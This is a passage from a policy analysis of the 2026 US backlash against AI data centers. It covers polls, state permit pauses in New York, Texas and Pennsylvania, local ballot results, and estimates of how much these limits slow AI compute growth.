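Opposition seems to weaken when companies promise to deal with its causes. An October poll found that companies could soften support for statewide moratoriums by committing to pay for the electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm, Chalfant (2026) reports in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*. Climate Power's *NEW POLLING* (2026) found that voters supported data centers running on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those running on fossil fuels by 16. Global Strategy Group's *NEW POLL RESULTS* (2026), which describes a second poll for Climate Power, also reports that voters were receptive to clean-powered sites. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and paid for both clean-energy polls, so it had a reason to hope for this answer. The polls also describe promises that companies keep, and voters may doubt that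 companies will keep them.

Cash payments are much less persuasive. In October Trump suggested that companies pay a "dividend" to people who live near data centers. Heatmap asked 2,500 registered voters that month what one-time payment they would accept, and a majority said no amount would be enough. Among those who named a price, the median was around $10,000, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). The developer NorthPoint offered $10,000 to residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, some of whom compared it to a bribe. People may accept a company paying for the damage it causes but resent being offered money for their consent.

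### New York, Texas and Pennsylvania

Governor Kathy Hochul's order of July 14 stops New York's environmental department from processing applications for discretionary permits, which officials have some freedom to refuse. The order covers new and expanded data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. *New York State E.O. 62*, a summary by ISOC LIVE, notes that adjoining sites count as one, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing a campus into smaller lots.

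The pause has several gaps. Applications that the department had already judged complete can proceed, and towns can keep issuing their own permits, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, education, medical care or research. An AI company might argue that a cluster it uses only for experiments is a research facility, although the order's examples of research are quantum computing and biomedicine.

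The order sets no deadline for the pause (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026). The pause ends when the state finishes a study of data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. News reports generally said it would last up to a year, which is Hochul's estimate.

Texas changed course more abruptly. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development". On August 3, 2026, he halted approvals for new data centers to connect to the grid until officials had audited them, and on September 21 he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for them too. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the audits cover electricity, water, tax breaks, effects on local communities and who owns each project.

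Texas's August pause on data center approvals could delay about 300 large data centers but doesn't cover many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the pause "all hat and no cattle" in a statement quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026).

Pennsylvania imposed conditions on new data centers instead of pausing them. Governor Josh Shapiro's August order took AI data centers off the state's fast track for permits and made developers pay their own power costs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pennsylvania just made itself one of the hardest US states*. 6abc's *Pa. Governor Shapiro sets new requirements for data center projects* (2026) reports that the state had more than 100 proposals at the time. Aton and Marshall (2026), in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit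 new data centers*, expected the order to halt new projects that local officials oppose. Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026) explains that developers can still avoid some of the standards.

More than 530 counties and towns had also restricted or banned data centers by August, according to NationofChange. But Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

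Technology companies argued that such bans would help China, ABC News reports, but the argument didn't stop Hochul or Abbott. The national-asset argument seems much less persuasive to governors, who have to answer for electricity bills, than to officials in Washington.

### The votes of November 3

Voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centers on November 3, and the side favoring restrictions on data centers won 46. Lundry, who built a website to track the results, calculates that this side took 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to overturn four rezonings for a data center, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

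These places aren't a fair sample of the country. A measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already upset, and 21 of the 47 were in Ohio. Restrictions did better when the ballot used the words "data center", averaging 76 percent support compared with 64 percent when it didn't. Five measures that only set general procedures, such as adopting township zoning, averaged 51 percent. The only defeat was one of these five, a rule in Harwood, North Dakota, that would have required an independent review and a hearing for large industrial projects.

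Data centers also featured in bigger races. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after running advertisements that called him "the face of data centers in Ohio". Cama reports that Husted had sponsored a bill on making data centers pay for new power generation, but this didn't protect him. In Texas, Abbott had already halted many new approvals, but he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt new approvals, according to Lundry.

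It is hard to tell how many votes the issue changed. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters by TrueDot.ai, only 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue.

TrueDot also ran an experiment that explains part of this gap. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all before asking how much, and only 33 percent said yes. OpenAI would benefit if politicians thought the issue was minor, but the random split makes the 24-point difference fairly convincing. Data centers probably moved some votes, but voters cared far more that year about corruption and the cost of living.

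### Blocked projects and the capacity still under construction

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. Data Center Watch counted 45 such projects, worth $68 billion, in the next three months, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The two counts total about $198 billion, although some delayed projects may appear in both.

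At $50 billion per gigawatt including chips, $198 billion would buy about 4 gigawatts. Announced prices often leave out the chips, so the true capacity could be several times larger.

There is only a rough figure for what companies are still building. Leodex's *Texas ends data center subsidies, demands grid infrastructure funding* gives 6.5 gigawatts under construction in Texas, about a fifth of the national total, which implies

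6.5 ÷ 0.2 = 32.5 gigawatts nationwide.

Opponents therefore blocked or delayed the equivalent of at least an eighth of the capacity under construction. This is too much for the industry to ignore, but a delayed project may still open, and a developer blocked in one town can propose a data center in another.

The trend may be getting worse for developers. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that cancellations doubled and projects worth an estimated $64 billion stopped in the third quarter. If that sum covers only cancellations, it is a more serious loss than a similar sum mostly from delays.

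### What New York's pause takes away

As of May 2026, data centers asking to connect to New York's grid wanted nearly 12 gigawatts. That sounds enormous, but Texas had requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of them from data centers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). New York's share of the two states' data-center requests is

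12 ÷ (12 + 0.9 × 474) ≈ 2.7 percent.

Its share of all US requests must be even smaller. Requests are also a poor measure of real plans, because developers often request power in several places but build in only one.

Suppose that without the pause, developers would have built a tenth of what they requested in New York, or 1.2 gigawatts. That is about 3.7 percent of the 32.5 gigawatts under construction nationally. Suppose also that total US compute doubles every seven months, as the record for a single site has been doing. If those projects disappeared completely and left the country with 3.7 percent less compute, the setback would be

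7 months × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − 0.037)) ≈ 0.38 months,

or about 12 days. If developers would have built three times as much in New York, the setback would still be only about five weeks.

The projects probably wouldn't disappear, either. The planned campus at Paducah, Kentucky, could hold all 1.2 gigawatts. Training can move to almost any place with power and a fast connection, and data centers that need to respond quickly to New Yorkers could go to a neighboring state. Moving would delay some projects by a year or more. A $19.4 billion project in Genesee County, for example, will be affected if it still needs state permits, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

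A developer could also stay in New York and build just below the threshold. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 49-megawatt site holds 35,000 H100s. At 40 percent use, they would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (35,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 7.1 million seconds,

or about 83 days. New York's pause would therefore allow a training run big enough to trigger the old federal reporting duty.

Texas has about a fifth of the capacity under construction, so stopping work there would matter far more than anything New York could do. But Abbott's halt applies only to new approvals, so companies can finish what they have started. State limits could slow AI noticeably if they spread to most places with spare power and land, but so far they have mainly changed where companies build and what they pay.

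### Bills, water or fear of AI

Most opponents seem more concerned about the data centers themselves than about the AI models they run. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills. AI harms and strain on the grid tied at 15 percent, and water use got 13 percent. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90 percent of public comments on data centers at hundreds of local government meetings were negative, mostly over water and power. People who attend such meetings are usually the most determined opponents, so the comments are better evidence of why they object than of how many people agree with them.

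Annenberg's survey provides the best test of whether fear of AI caused the 12-point rise in opposition. If it had, people should also have become more worried about AI. But over the same four months, the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed at about 39 percent, and the share saying government had done too little to regulate it stayed at 68 percent. Something other than fear of AI must therefore explain most of the rise.

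Milltown's survey suggests that fear of AI still plays some part in the opposition. Only a small fraction of opponents lived near a data center, and Axios interpreted the results as a sign that data centers had become a stand-in for anger about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that only 8 percent of Americans know for certain they live near one. But people who live far from a data center can still worry about their electricity bills, and "AI harms" could mean lost jobs or fake videos as easily as losing control of superintelligence.

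Safety advocates and local opponents have cooperated most clearly on Sanders's federal moratorium bill, which combines their demands. The local measures Lundry tracked cover particular projects, size limits, pauses and zoning, and none of his categories includes rules for AI models. The two groups still have reasons to cooperate, since local opponents have won almost everywhere they could vote and safety advocates need votes for a national policy. But the 25-point support for clean-powered data centers suggests that the alliance could easily split.

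### What the permitting act says about the backlash

Sixteen days after the election, the Senate passed the 2026 permitting act, which makes it easier to build the power lines and pipelines that data centers need. The timing supports the view that opposition has changed only who pays. Lawmakers had just watched data centers lose 46 of 47 local votes, and they responded with rules about transmission costs. Cama reported in July that the leaders of both parties had declined to endorse a national moratorium. According to Heatmap News, supporters of the act said it would force data centers to protect people from higher bills, a policy many winning Democrats had just campaigned on. The act at least partly addressed voters' concerns about bills but did almost nothing about their concerns about AI.

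Supporters of limits could more hopefully conclude that the backlash made it normal for the federal government to regulate data centers. The industry offered few conditions in July 2025 but has since accepted a pledge and a law on power costs, and the companies in the American Infrastructure Alliance have offered to help states write standards, hoping to avoid bans. Once officials have a legal definition of a data center and regular reports on its electricity use, they could more easily ask which chips it contains.

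The election itself can't have caused these concessions, because the companies signed their pledge eight months earlier and the September version of the act already made data centers pay more for transmission. Public opposition may still have caused them, since Gallup had found by early March that most people were opposed. But utilities had their own reasons to want data centers to pay, and would probably have pressed for much of this without it.

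So far the evidence favors the view that opposition has changed only who pays. Every condition the industry has accepted because of the backlash concerns money, power, jobs or the local environment. Even Texas, which demands to know who owns each project, doesn't ask what the owner will train there. The view that regulation is now normal is mainly a prediction, and several decisions in 2027 could test it:

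| Decision in 2027 | If opposition changes only who pays | If opposition helps to limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York finishes its study | The pause ends once developers pay for the grid and meet environmental rules | The state also requires owners to report their computing power |
| Texas legislators respond to the audits | They pass laws on bills, water and tax breaks | They make ownership reports permanent and add chips or training runs |
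| States write standards with the alliance | The standards cover costs, jobs and taxes | At least one state adds duties for the models at a site |
| Congress considers the frontier-model bills | Members who campaigned against data centers vote much like their colleagues | Those members support the bills more often than similar colleagues |
| Congress revisits data-center reporting | Reports cover only electricity | Reports include large clusters or training runs |

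The vote on frontier models would be the most informative, because it would distinguish politicians who object to AI from those who object to its effect on electricity prices. Comparing members of the same party would help, since Democrats may support AI rules for other reasons. A vote on the federal moratorium would be harder to interpret, because a politician could support it because of electricity prices alone.

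Congress could instead override state and local bans. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) warns that without public support, "the fight for U.S. AI dominance will be significantly hindered". Trump's December 2025 order called for a draft law that would leave state rules on data-center infrastructure alone, so his administration would have to reverse its position to support an override. An override would mean that the national-asset argument had prevailed even over limits that voters had approved by large margins.
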